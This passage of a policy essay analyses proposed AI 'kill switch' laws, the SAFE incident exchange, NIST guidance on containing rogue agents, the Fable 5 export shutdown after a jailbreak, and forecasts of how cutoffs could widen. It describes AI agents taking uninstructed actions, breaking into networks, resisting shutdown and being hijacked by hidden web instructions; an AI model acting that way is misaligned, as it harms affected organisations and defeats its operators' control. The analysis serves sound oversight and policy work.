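Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, though neither could block it. The order would also have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which is probably the bill's most useful limit. If the department shut down a model with millions of users because one agent had handed out refunds, a court would almost certainly find that disproportionate.

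After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, and tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. It would also have to confirm to the department that it had complied, and the department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review. This is the only audit in the bill, so no one would audit whether the incident had met the definition or whether the department had suspended the right accounts.

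Congress and the courts would check the government's power. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the order and the company that received it, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require a public version. Information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom of information laws unless it was already public. That would protect trade secrets and details that might help an attacker, but outsiders would struggle to tell how the department was interpreting "loss of control".

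A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Court review is a safeguard for a company facing the shutdown of its main product, but a weaker one against small orders. If the department ordered a company to suspend one customer's account, the company would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day by refusing and would lose very little by complying. Even with a strong case, the customer could not use the bill's appeal procedure, which is open only to the company. The customer might be able to sue under general administrative law, but that would take longer and cost more.

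The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for turning a model back on, so an order would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it.

### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Opponents of an earlier bill used the term "kill switch" to criticize it. In June 2010 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had pressed YouTube over al-Qaeda videos two years earlier, proposed a cybersecurity law with two colleagues. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and order the operators of critical networks to take protective measures. Civil liberties groups feared it would harm online speech, and the press called it an "internet kill switch".

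The sponsors replied that a 1934 law already let the president shut down communications networks when war threatened, and that their bill was more precise. In early 2011, after Egypt's government had cut off the country's internet, they introduced a new version that expressly denied officials any authority to shut down the internet. Neither version became law.

Lieu's office makes a similar argument, saying the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If so, the government can already cut off a model with a law Congress wrote for another purpose, and a dedicated power with reports and court review might be an improvement. But the bill would leave the export law in place, so officials could use whichever law was more convenient. The bill also would not have covered the case his office cites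 unless something else had gone wrong, because a model's ability to hack is not a covered incident.

The 2010 bill was more cautious than the current one in one respect, because its emergency measures would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them. But it covered networks that almost everyone depends on, whereas the Kill Switch Act would reach the products of a handful of companies. That difference may shrink as more businesses come to rely on the same few models. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services. The Kill Switch Act would require only that the secretary consider this risk when writing the rules.

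Supporters of the bill reply that a reliable off switch would help the industry. Moran says AI should keep advancing while people remain able to control it, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll supports the half of the bill that requires companies to have a switch, but it is weaker evidence on who should be allowed to order its use, or for what.

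### Where the bills stand

By late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a stronger position by then, because his party won both chambers in November's elections and has made him chair of its House caucus. But the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final law, and President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

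Under a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This is a higher bar than an unintended goal, but officials would not have to wait for an incident. The bill would also cover unreleased models, which the Kill Switch Act largely leaves out. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of the bill's two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

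Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. Kennedy says the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. This would remove the risk that officials will abuse the switch, but leave the decision with companies that would lose money by using it.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to approve his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he worried an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study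 the risks.

Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay, and in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* he calls his bill imperfect but necessary. Paul's question is fair for any bill that relies on a word like "advanced". The House bill largely avoids the problem by using dollar thresholds, because the maker of a prescription program is unlikely to earn $500 million from it. But if the program ran on a large model that the government had shut down, doctors would still lose it. Kennedy's bill had not passed by early December.

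### California's panel

Before any of these bills existed, California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), the duty applied to models that companies directly control, so it would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns about innovation and about smaller models that might be dangerous but would have been exempt.

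On 18 September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order calling for a panel of experts. Its four members include Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists the subjects on which the state wanted recommendations:

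- placing independent inspectors inside AI companies
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file
- creating a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control

An independent check on the switch would go beyond the federal bill, whose audit begins only after an order. But it would cover only the switch itself, not anyone's decision to use it. The last item would expand the list of events that companies must report, although nobody has yet settled who could order a shutdown or when.

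Newsom's order did not itself require companies to install anything. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* gives 16 November as the deadline for recommendations, and none seem to be public.

### An exchange for incident reports

The proposal that most resembles GIFCT is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, has drafted rules for it. Members would report incidents in which an AI system entered another organisation's systems without authorisation, breached confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected this was unauthorised. They would also report some near misses.

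According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, it would publish the basic facts within 30 days, then describe its repairs within 90 days. An Nvidia executive compared the scheme to NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems, in which investigators can learn from flight recorders.

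SAFE's criteria are more concrete than "loss of control", because someone can usually establish whether a system entered a network without permission. They also apply regardless of intention, so a company would have to report a break-in even if its agent had mistaken the target for a simulation.

SAFE would not cut off any AI agents. It would look for recurring failures and recommend security measures, and each member would decide what to do about its own agents. Members would preserve records of the identities and credentials that an agent used, but to investigate the incident, not to give other companies a list of agents to block. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers", with some influence but no vote.

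The draft offers no legal protection to companies that disclose embarrassing failures, so some may keep quiet. It was open for public comment in August, and no final version seems to have appeared by December.

### Federal guidance on stopping agents

The federal government has produced guidance but no law. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

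Among other things, companies should give agents only the access they need and build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" the agents' actions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the later stages, in which companies should have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for failures of the monitors themselves. They should check that monitoring and shutdown work before restarting an agent, and may share details of incidents with NIST and the National Security Agency.

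The guidance defines its subject more carefully than the Kill Switch Act does. An incident must involve "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The refunding agent's actions would probably not qualify unless the sums were large. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. If a criminal hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the misuse falls outside the definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sums up the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

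The definition still extends well beyond catastrophes, and the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outsiders as examples. But a company that follows the guidance is stopping its own agents, so it suffers much of the harm if it stops one too readily, and it can fix the mistake without anyone else's permission.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves the people whom rogue agents harm dangerously exposed. The guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but the whole document is voluntary, so a victim could not insist on it. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that by early December CISA had issued separate advice on containing intrusions that use AI agents. That advice is for the organisations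 under attack, which can shut an intruder out of their own systems but have no power over the model the intruder is using.

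## Would a cutoff for AI agents widen in the same way?

The argument that a cutoff would widen relies on an analogy with the hash lists. It has five premises:

1. The mechanism works equally well whatever the reason for using it.
2. Once somebody has built it, each further use costs little.
3. Crises keep creating demand for new uses.
4. The category that should limit it is vague.
5. The people it wrongly hits have too little influence to stop it.

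These premises make widening likely but not certain. Adding to NCMEC's list takes little effort, and the people it wrongly affects have difficulty complaining, yet the list has stayed narrow, probably because its operators cannot change the definition they apply. If the analogy holds, a cutoff with a precise trigger could stay narrow even if everything else favoured widening, so the premise about vagueness probably matters most.

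### What a cutoff can reach

An AI agent with an email account, a payment card and a web browser can book a flight, but it can also commit fraud, copy films, send money to someone under sanctions or post campaign messages. A hash list can stop only copies of files already on it, whereas suspending an agent's account stops whatever the agent was doing. The same power would therefore be useful to a bank's fraud team, a film studio and an official who dislikes a campaign, which gives more reason to worry about function creep with agents than with images.

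Shutting down a whole model is a poor way to stop minor offences, though, because it cuts off every user. Suppose a million customers use a model and 50 of them have their agents pirate films. A shutdown would cut off 19,999 innocent customers for every pirate, while suspending the 50 accounts would cut off no innocent customers. Any spread to ordinary offences will probably happen through account suspensions. The AI Kill Switch Act is also loosest on suspensions, since it would require companies to be able to suspend accounts over any violation of law or of their own terms.

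Adding a reason for suspension takes a company almost no engineering work, but each suspension loses it a customer, which adding a hash does not. This protects large customers much better than small ones. A company will think carefully before cutting off a business that spends $500,000 a year. But if a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 20-minute review of someone who pays $20 a month uses up the whole month's fee, so the company has a reason to trust an automatic alarm instead.

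### From weapons to model copying

AI companies already have a channel for sharing safety warnings, and at least some have used it against rivals who copy their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members agreed in March 2025 to share: flaws such as jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, presents the scheme as a response to public safety threats, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

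A week after that update, the Forum published a paper on "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and it becomes adversarial when an outsider does it without permission. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) argues that the practice is a safety risk because a copy can acquire the original's skills, such as writing code, but little of its safety training.

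On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying that broke their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

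The companies say the copying is extensive. According to an analysis published by Just Security, Anthropic claims that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In September, after American developers had taken their warnings to the authorities, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

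The Forum can argue that nothing has widened, because its agreement covers unauthorised access and opening thousands of fraudulent accounts fits that description. The safety argument is also real. But if a rival copied a model and gave the copy safeguards as good as the original's, the danger would be gone, and the copying would still break the terms of service and cost the developer money. American officials reportedly put such losses at billions of dollars in profit a year. A channel used to find breaches of terms therefore has a commercial use beyond its stated purpose.

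This is closer to Koops's idea of function creep than the creation of the terrorism database was. The companies announced their new purpose in 2016, but the public learned of this purpose from anonymous sources, about a year after the agreement. The case also supports the premise that adding a use takes little extra effort, because the companies had already built a channel for exchanging jailbreaks.

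The companies reportedly shared information to help detect copying, but nobody has reported that they exchanged lists of customers to ban or that one cut off a customer on another's word. If they did, they would face context errors again. The Forum concedes in its own paper that people can use every method it describes for harmless reasons. A teacher who asks a model to explain in detail how it graded an essay might look in the logs like someone collecting its reasoning to train a copy.

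### A crisis and an export law

Crises have driven demand for AI cutoffs, as they did for the terrorism list. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within days of the Hugging Face breach, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes a separate proposal by six lawmakers for mandatory security audits.

But a crisis may not widen a power that already covers it. After the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, companies needed a new list because the old ones covered only child abuse. An agent that breaks into a company gives officials a reason to use a cutoff for its stated purpose. Widespread fraud by agents, or mass automated campaign messages before an election, would be more likely to widen the cutoff's use.

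In June 2026 a crisis led officials to widen an export law. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about it. About a day later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access the models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

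The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the government's case as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and acted only after it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, and that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

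The legal authority was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but never on this scale. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it covered foreigners from every country and did not say which military uses the models had made possible. It also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

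Whether either provision applies depends on whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer abroad receives answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the government's reading is a considerable stretch. Regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. They also do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, as an export, although a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original source code. So the chance of users copying a model through its answers hardly seems enough to make every answer an export.

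Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, because the rules control information needed to develop or use certain products, and a model's answers might contain such information. But he doubts that this reasoning covers all foreign access, and notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote use. Legislators would have had little reason to pass it if the law already covered remote use.

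One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. A week later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The models had been unavailable for 18 days.

The order is weak evidence that cutoffs drift towards trivial purposes, because preventing cyberattacks is close to the usual reason for wanting a cutoff. But it shows officials stretching a power under pressure. They applied a rule about particular military users to nearly everyone outside the United States, without a vote in Congress and ten days after an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI. Neither the companies nor the public could have predicted this from reading the rule.

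### What a loose word can do

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is close to a test of whether a law's wording matters, because the department used two laws against one company over the same conduct. Anthropic had a $200 million contract but would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both laws. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

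Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation made under a law that defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that this definition did not describe a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she saw no sign of genuine fear, since the Pentagon had kept trying to work with the company after calling it a danger.

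The law behind the other designation covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its reasons did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt that Anthropic had noble intentions. The Pentagon said the ruling completely validated its position. Anthropic disagreed and had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

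The phrase "an adversary" protected the company, but "otherwise manipulate" did not. The appeals court attributed the different outcomes to the wording, though that may not be the whole explanation, because different judges heard the two cases and Lin also relied on the Constitution. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the decision could turn a tool associated with hostile suppliers into one that officials can use against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way.

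The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and a customer may reasonably refuse a product that doesn't meet its needs. The ruling also leaves the rest of the federal government free to use Claude. The case is therefore evidence about how courts read loose definitions, not an example of an agent cutoff widening.

The ruling against Anthropic still bears on the AI Kill Switch Act, because the same appeals court would hear challenges to shutdown orders. A company whose agent had only handed out too many refunds would ask the judges to interpret the bill's broad definition of loss of control in light of its more serious examples. Anthropic made a similar argument and lost. It said the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that the whole definition in its case required a bad motive. Other judges might decide differently about another law, but companies could not count on a court to narrow the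 bill's definition.

### Who notices, and who can sue

Cutoffs are easier to notice than additions to a hash list, because an agent's owner can see that it has stopped working. Anthropic announced the June order on the day it arrived, and complaints from abroad soon followed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt the people who use such models to defend networks. According to an analysis at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its new model as free of export-control risk. By contrast, outsiders still cannot tell how many hashes have been added under GIFCT's flexible criteria since 2022.

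But people can see a cutoff without learning why it happened. The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic, and a customer whose account is suspended may be told only that they broke the terms of service. Milder measures are also harder to see. The House bill would have the secretary consider slowing a model before shutting it off, which is sensible, but a customer could easily mistake a slowed agent for a bad connection.

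The companies affected can also sue. Anthropic received the Pentagon's letters on 4 March and filed its California case on 9 March, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Legion LegalTech sued 11 days after it lost access to Fable 5. But the adult performers who suspected that their photographs were on GIFCT's list could not confirm it. In this respect, the history of the lists is a poor guide to what would happen if officials cut off a major developer.

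Even so, a lawsuit gets a company a hearing but may not get it the result it wants. Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon work in November, and Fable 5 returned after a negotiation rather than a judgment. Smaller customers are worse off. Legion told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable, and an individual with one suspended agent would seldom find it worthwhile to sue. The premise that wrongly affected people lack influence is therefore false for developers and large customers but probably true for most account holders.

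Auditors would have an easier time with agents than with child-abuse images, because reading a record of an agent's messages and payments is not in itself a crime. Auditors could take copies away and have several people judge the same case independently. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days, so records exist, but that period might run out before anybody complained. Customers' confidential business in the records would also be an obstacle.

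This advantage makes an audit possible but does not guarantee one. For example, apparently no one has published a check of GIFCT's entries.

### Some widening may be right

Some extensions of the hash lists were improvements, though arguing from these lists can make every extension sound like a failure. Few people would want to abolish the lists of intimate images, or to exclude the Christchurch video from the terrorism list because the gunman belonged to no designated group. A cutoff reserved for catastrophe might also fail in the emergency it was meant for.

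One reason is that the early signs of a catastrophe can look minor. In June officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether a jailbreak was a step towards a cyber weapon or a way to find a few old bugs. If the officials were right, a law that made them wait for a disaster would have been useless. Another reason is that staff who suspend fraudulent agents every week find out which credentials stop an agent and which only slow it down, instead of having to learn this during an emergency.

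Narrow powers can also push officials towards worse tools. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy organisation, blames the June shutdown on the lack of any option between doing nothing and switching off two models worldwide. He proposes graduated responses: repair and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, restricted access for a moderate risk, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. A power that also covered lesser problems might therefore do less harm than one that officials could use only in the worst case. Similarly, a separate terrorism database may have eased some of the pressure to widen NCMEC's list.

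These arguments show that a wider power can be better than a narrow one, but not that officials or companies should widen it by themselves. Koops's complaint is about changes that nobody acknowledges, so it does not apply to a legislature that votes to cover fraud. Even Anthropic, the company subject to the June order, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear process set out in law, though it objects to how this block happened. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards if Washington is going to switch models on and off.

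Making decisions openly is slow, and an agent may need to be cut off within minutes, so legislators could settle in advance which kinds of conduct a cutoff covers and leave individual cases to people who can act quickly. The list of covered conduct could be public while detection methods stay secret, because knowing that a cutoff covers fraud does not tell fraudsters how a company detects them.

A public decision can still be a bad one. In 2013 the Russian parliament voted for the law that officials used against opposition news sites. An open vote lets opponents object before the change takes effect, which helps a good deal where they have courts and elections to turn to, but less elsewhere.

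### Forecasts for the four kinds of widening

A hash list or a cutoff can widen in its purposes, participants, consequences or legal force. The percentages below are judgements, not the output of a model. Two of them assume that leading AI developers start telling one another which customers' agents they have suspended. No such exchange is publicly known, but the Frontier Model Forum already gives them a place to start one.

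| What widens | Condition | Forecast | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes, in a channel between companies | Developers share the identities of suspended customers | 80% that within two years they use it against model copying or ordinary fraud | A company says so, or the channel's rules name either one | An outside audit finds only break-ins, weapons and loss of control |
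| Purposes, in government orders | Congress passes a shutdown power with triggers as loose as the House bill's | 20% that within three years officials use it over an incident with no serious harm, concealment or resistance to shutdown | The report to Congress, or a lawsuit, describes such an incident | Every published order concerns one of those three things |
| Participants | The Forum keeps its sharing agreement | 80% that a non-member has joined by the end of 2027 | The Forum announces it | 2027 ends without an announcement, or members leave |
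| Consequences | Developers share the identities of suspended customers | 55% that within three years a large supplier suspends customers on another's word, without its own review | Terms of service make a ban elsewhere sufficient grounds | Audits or court records show a fresh review each time |
| Legal force | An AI system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage by mid-2028 | 60% that by January 2029 federal law requires the largest developers to be able to shut down their models | The president signs such a law, or Congress overrides a veto | The next Congress ends without one |

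The forecast for new purposes in a company channel is high because some companies have already used the Forum against copying, about a year after their agreement. Fraud would be an easy next step, since few people would defend the fraudsters. Lawful political activity is a much less likely target. A 10% chance over the same two years seems about right for the United States, because companies would expect lawsuits and have not publicly built a shared list of political material, even under pressure from senators. A confirmed political case would show that the analogy with the lists was too optimistic.

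Government orders will probably widen more slowly than company channels. Each order would be visible and expensive, and the reaction to the June shutdown gives officials a reason to be careful. The figure is not lower mainly because of the appeals court's reading of "otherwise manipulate."

More participants are likely because the Forum has said that it wants them. In February it planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers. Fear of breaking competition law may hold some companies back. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to reduce that fear. If Congress passed it, participants would probably join faster. Members can also leave, as X left GIFCT.

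Consequences are the hardest to forecast, and 55% is little better than a guess. Reviewing small accounts costs money, so a supplier that receives a warning about a $20-a-month customer can save by acting on it unchecked, as JustPaste.it could by trusting GIFCT's entries. But suppliers compete for customers, which was never a factor with hash lists, and some may advertise that they review every case.

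The chance that a cutoff gains legal force depends heavily on whether a disaster happens. Without one, Congress has perhaps a 30% chance of passing such a law by January 2029. The Associated Press reports that 64% of Americans think AI has developed too fast, and that one campaigner for compulsory audits sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. But President Trump could veto a bill. A law requiring companies to be able to shut down their models would not by itself widen the power. A clause requiring them to suspend any account the government names would be a stronger sign of widening, because it would let officials decide whose agents may run.

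## Which limits could hold a cutoff to its purpose?

In her 2021 slides on GIFCT's database, Douek called for guardrails on "creep", along with transparency, oversight and ways to correct mistakes, but did not say what the guardrails should be. For an agent cutoff, they would be rules about what can trigger it, how long it lasts, who must agree, which lists it affects, what officials publish and who checks. Each rule helps prevent some kinds of creep but does little about others.

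### A closed list of triggers

A legislature can list the events that permit a cutoff and give officials no power to add to them. To keep the list closed, drafters mostly need to leave out the word "including" and any catch-all phrase. A closed list limits a cutoff's purposes, but it limits the consequences only if the law also states which actions each event allows. It doesn't affect how many companies take part.

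NCMEC's list is the best evidence that a fixed definition can hold, since its auditors disputed only 59 of 538,922 entries. The definition held partly because, as Douek describes, people almost universally agree about child-abuse images. Officials and companies, by contrast, would have reasons to extend a cutoff for AI agents beyond its purpose.

A closed list can also be too long from the start. The delayed-notice search power, for example, covered every federal offence. Officials and courts can also avoid a list's limits by using a different power. English copyright law allowed website blocking only for copyright infringement, but the courts then found they had a general power to order sites blocked for other wrongs. In June the Commerce Department used an export rule to shut off two AI models.

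A law can try to prevent this by declaring itself the only authority for a cutoff. In 1978 Congress made its surveillance statutes the exclusive means of wiretapping inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency intercepted calls without the warrants those statutes required, and the public found out only in December 2005. An exclusivity clause gives courts a rule to enforce, but they can enforce it only after someone discovers the breach.

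### Expiry dates

An expiry date can apply to a power or to a single order. When a power expires, legislators must vote again to keep it, and they can review how its purposes, participants, consequences and legal force have changed since the last vote. An expiry date on an order mainly limits consequences, since it prevents an account from staying suspended just because everyone has forgotten about it.

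The Patriot Act allows a rough comparison between powers that expire and powers that don't. Congress gave 16 of the act's surveillance provisions an expiry date but exempted delayed-notice warrants, which officials still use mostly in drug cases. One of the 16, Section 215, let the FBI demand business records in terrorism investigations. A secret court accepted it as authority for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, as documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The section's next expiry date gave opponents leverage that critics of delayed-notice warrants never had. Congress ended the bulk collection when it renewed the section in June 2015, and let the section lapse in 2020.

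That is one success, and it needed a leak. Congress had already made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in 2006.

Expiry dates are weakest when the official who holds the power can also renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as President Trump did in 2019 over his emergency at the Mexican border.

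### Approval by several independent bodies

Suppose three bodies consider each proposed suspension separately, and each approves 1 in 20 unjustified requests and 90% of justified ones. If any two approvals are enough, about 1 in 140 unjustified requests and 97% of justified ones succeed. Requiring all three approvals would let through only 1 in 8,000 unjustified requests, but would block 27% of justified ones.

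These figures hold only if the bodies make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on one agency's summary, they will tend to make the same mistake, and three approvals will be worth little more than one. In the Dutch police experiment, officers agreed more often when they could see earlier votes, so the bodies should record their decisions before seeing one another's.

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the secretary of homeland security consult two other officials, but both serve the same president and neither could block a cutoff.

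A rule like this mainly protects a cutoff's purposes, because no single body can add a new ground. It can also limit a cutoff's consequences if shutting down a whole model needs more approvals than suspending an account. There is little evidence that such a rule holds. Apple's rule that groups in two countries must supply a hash was never used. Judges have refused very few requests for delayed-notice warrants. Investigators may have prepared their requests carefully, or judges may have approved them out of habit, and the totals don't show which.

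### Checking a secret list with cryptography

Outsiders also need to know that the approvals happened. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three checks for lists that the public cannot read. They started from Apple's plan for scanning photographs, which relied on private set intersection, a way for two parties to find the items their lists share without disclosing anything else about the lists (Decentralized Thoughts, *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System*, 2021).

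A service can hide a list by raising each hash to a secret power, using a kind of arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse. A toy version keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the secret power is 3 and the hashes are 4 and 9, the service distributes 18 (the remainder from 4³ = 64) and 16 (the remainder from 9³ = 729). Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to guess the power.

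**Proof that named groups approved the list.** According to Scheffler and Mayer, this check uses threshold signatures from the child-safety groups that supply the hashes. A threshold signature is valid only if enough members of a group help make it. Suppose the signing key is 7 and approval requires any two of three organisations. A dealer picks a line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 3*x*, and gives the organisations its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. One value could belong to a line with any starting point, but two values fix the line. The first two give the key as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7.

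Nobody has to reassemble the key. If *m* is a number computed from the list, one organisation signs by calculating *m*¹⁰ and another by calculating *m*¹³. Software then combines the two results in the same proportions:

$$\frac{(m^{10})^2}{m^{13}}=m^{7}$$

A phone can check the combined signature against a single public key and reject any list that lacks a valid signature. The researchers' prototype code, *public-verification* (2021), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (citp), uses BLS signatures, which can be combined in this way. The organisations approve the real hashes but phones receive disguised ones, so the service must also prove that it made the disguised set from the approved set.

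**Proof that an item is absent.** A newspaper might want to know that its photograph of a protest is not on the list. In one standard method, the service disguises the photograph's hash with the same secret power and publishes the result. In the toy version, a hash of 13 becomes 12, because 13³ is 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 12. The listed values are 18 and 16, so the photograph isn't on the list.

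The service could cheat by using a different power for the photograph. To rule this out, it raises a known number, such as 2, to the secret power and publishes the result, 8. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the power that turned 2 into 8 also turned 13 into 12. Such a proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

The proof covers one hash, and a cropped copy of the photograph might have a different one. A service also cannot tell everyone whether a given file is on the list, because offenders would ask about their own files. Scheffler and colleagues therefore offer the proof for particular lawful content.

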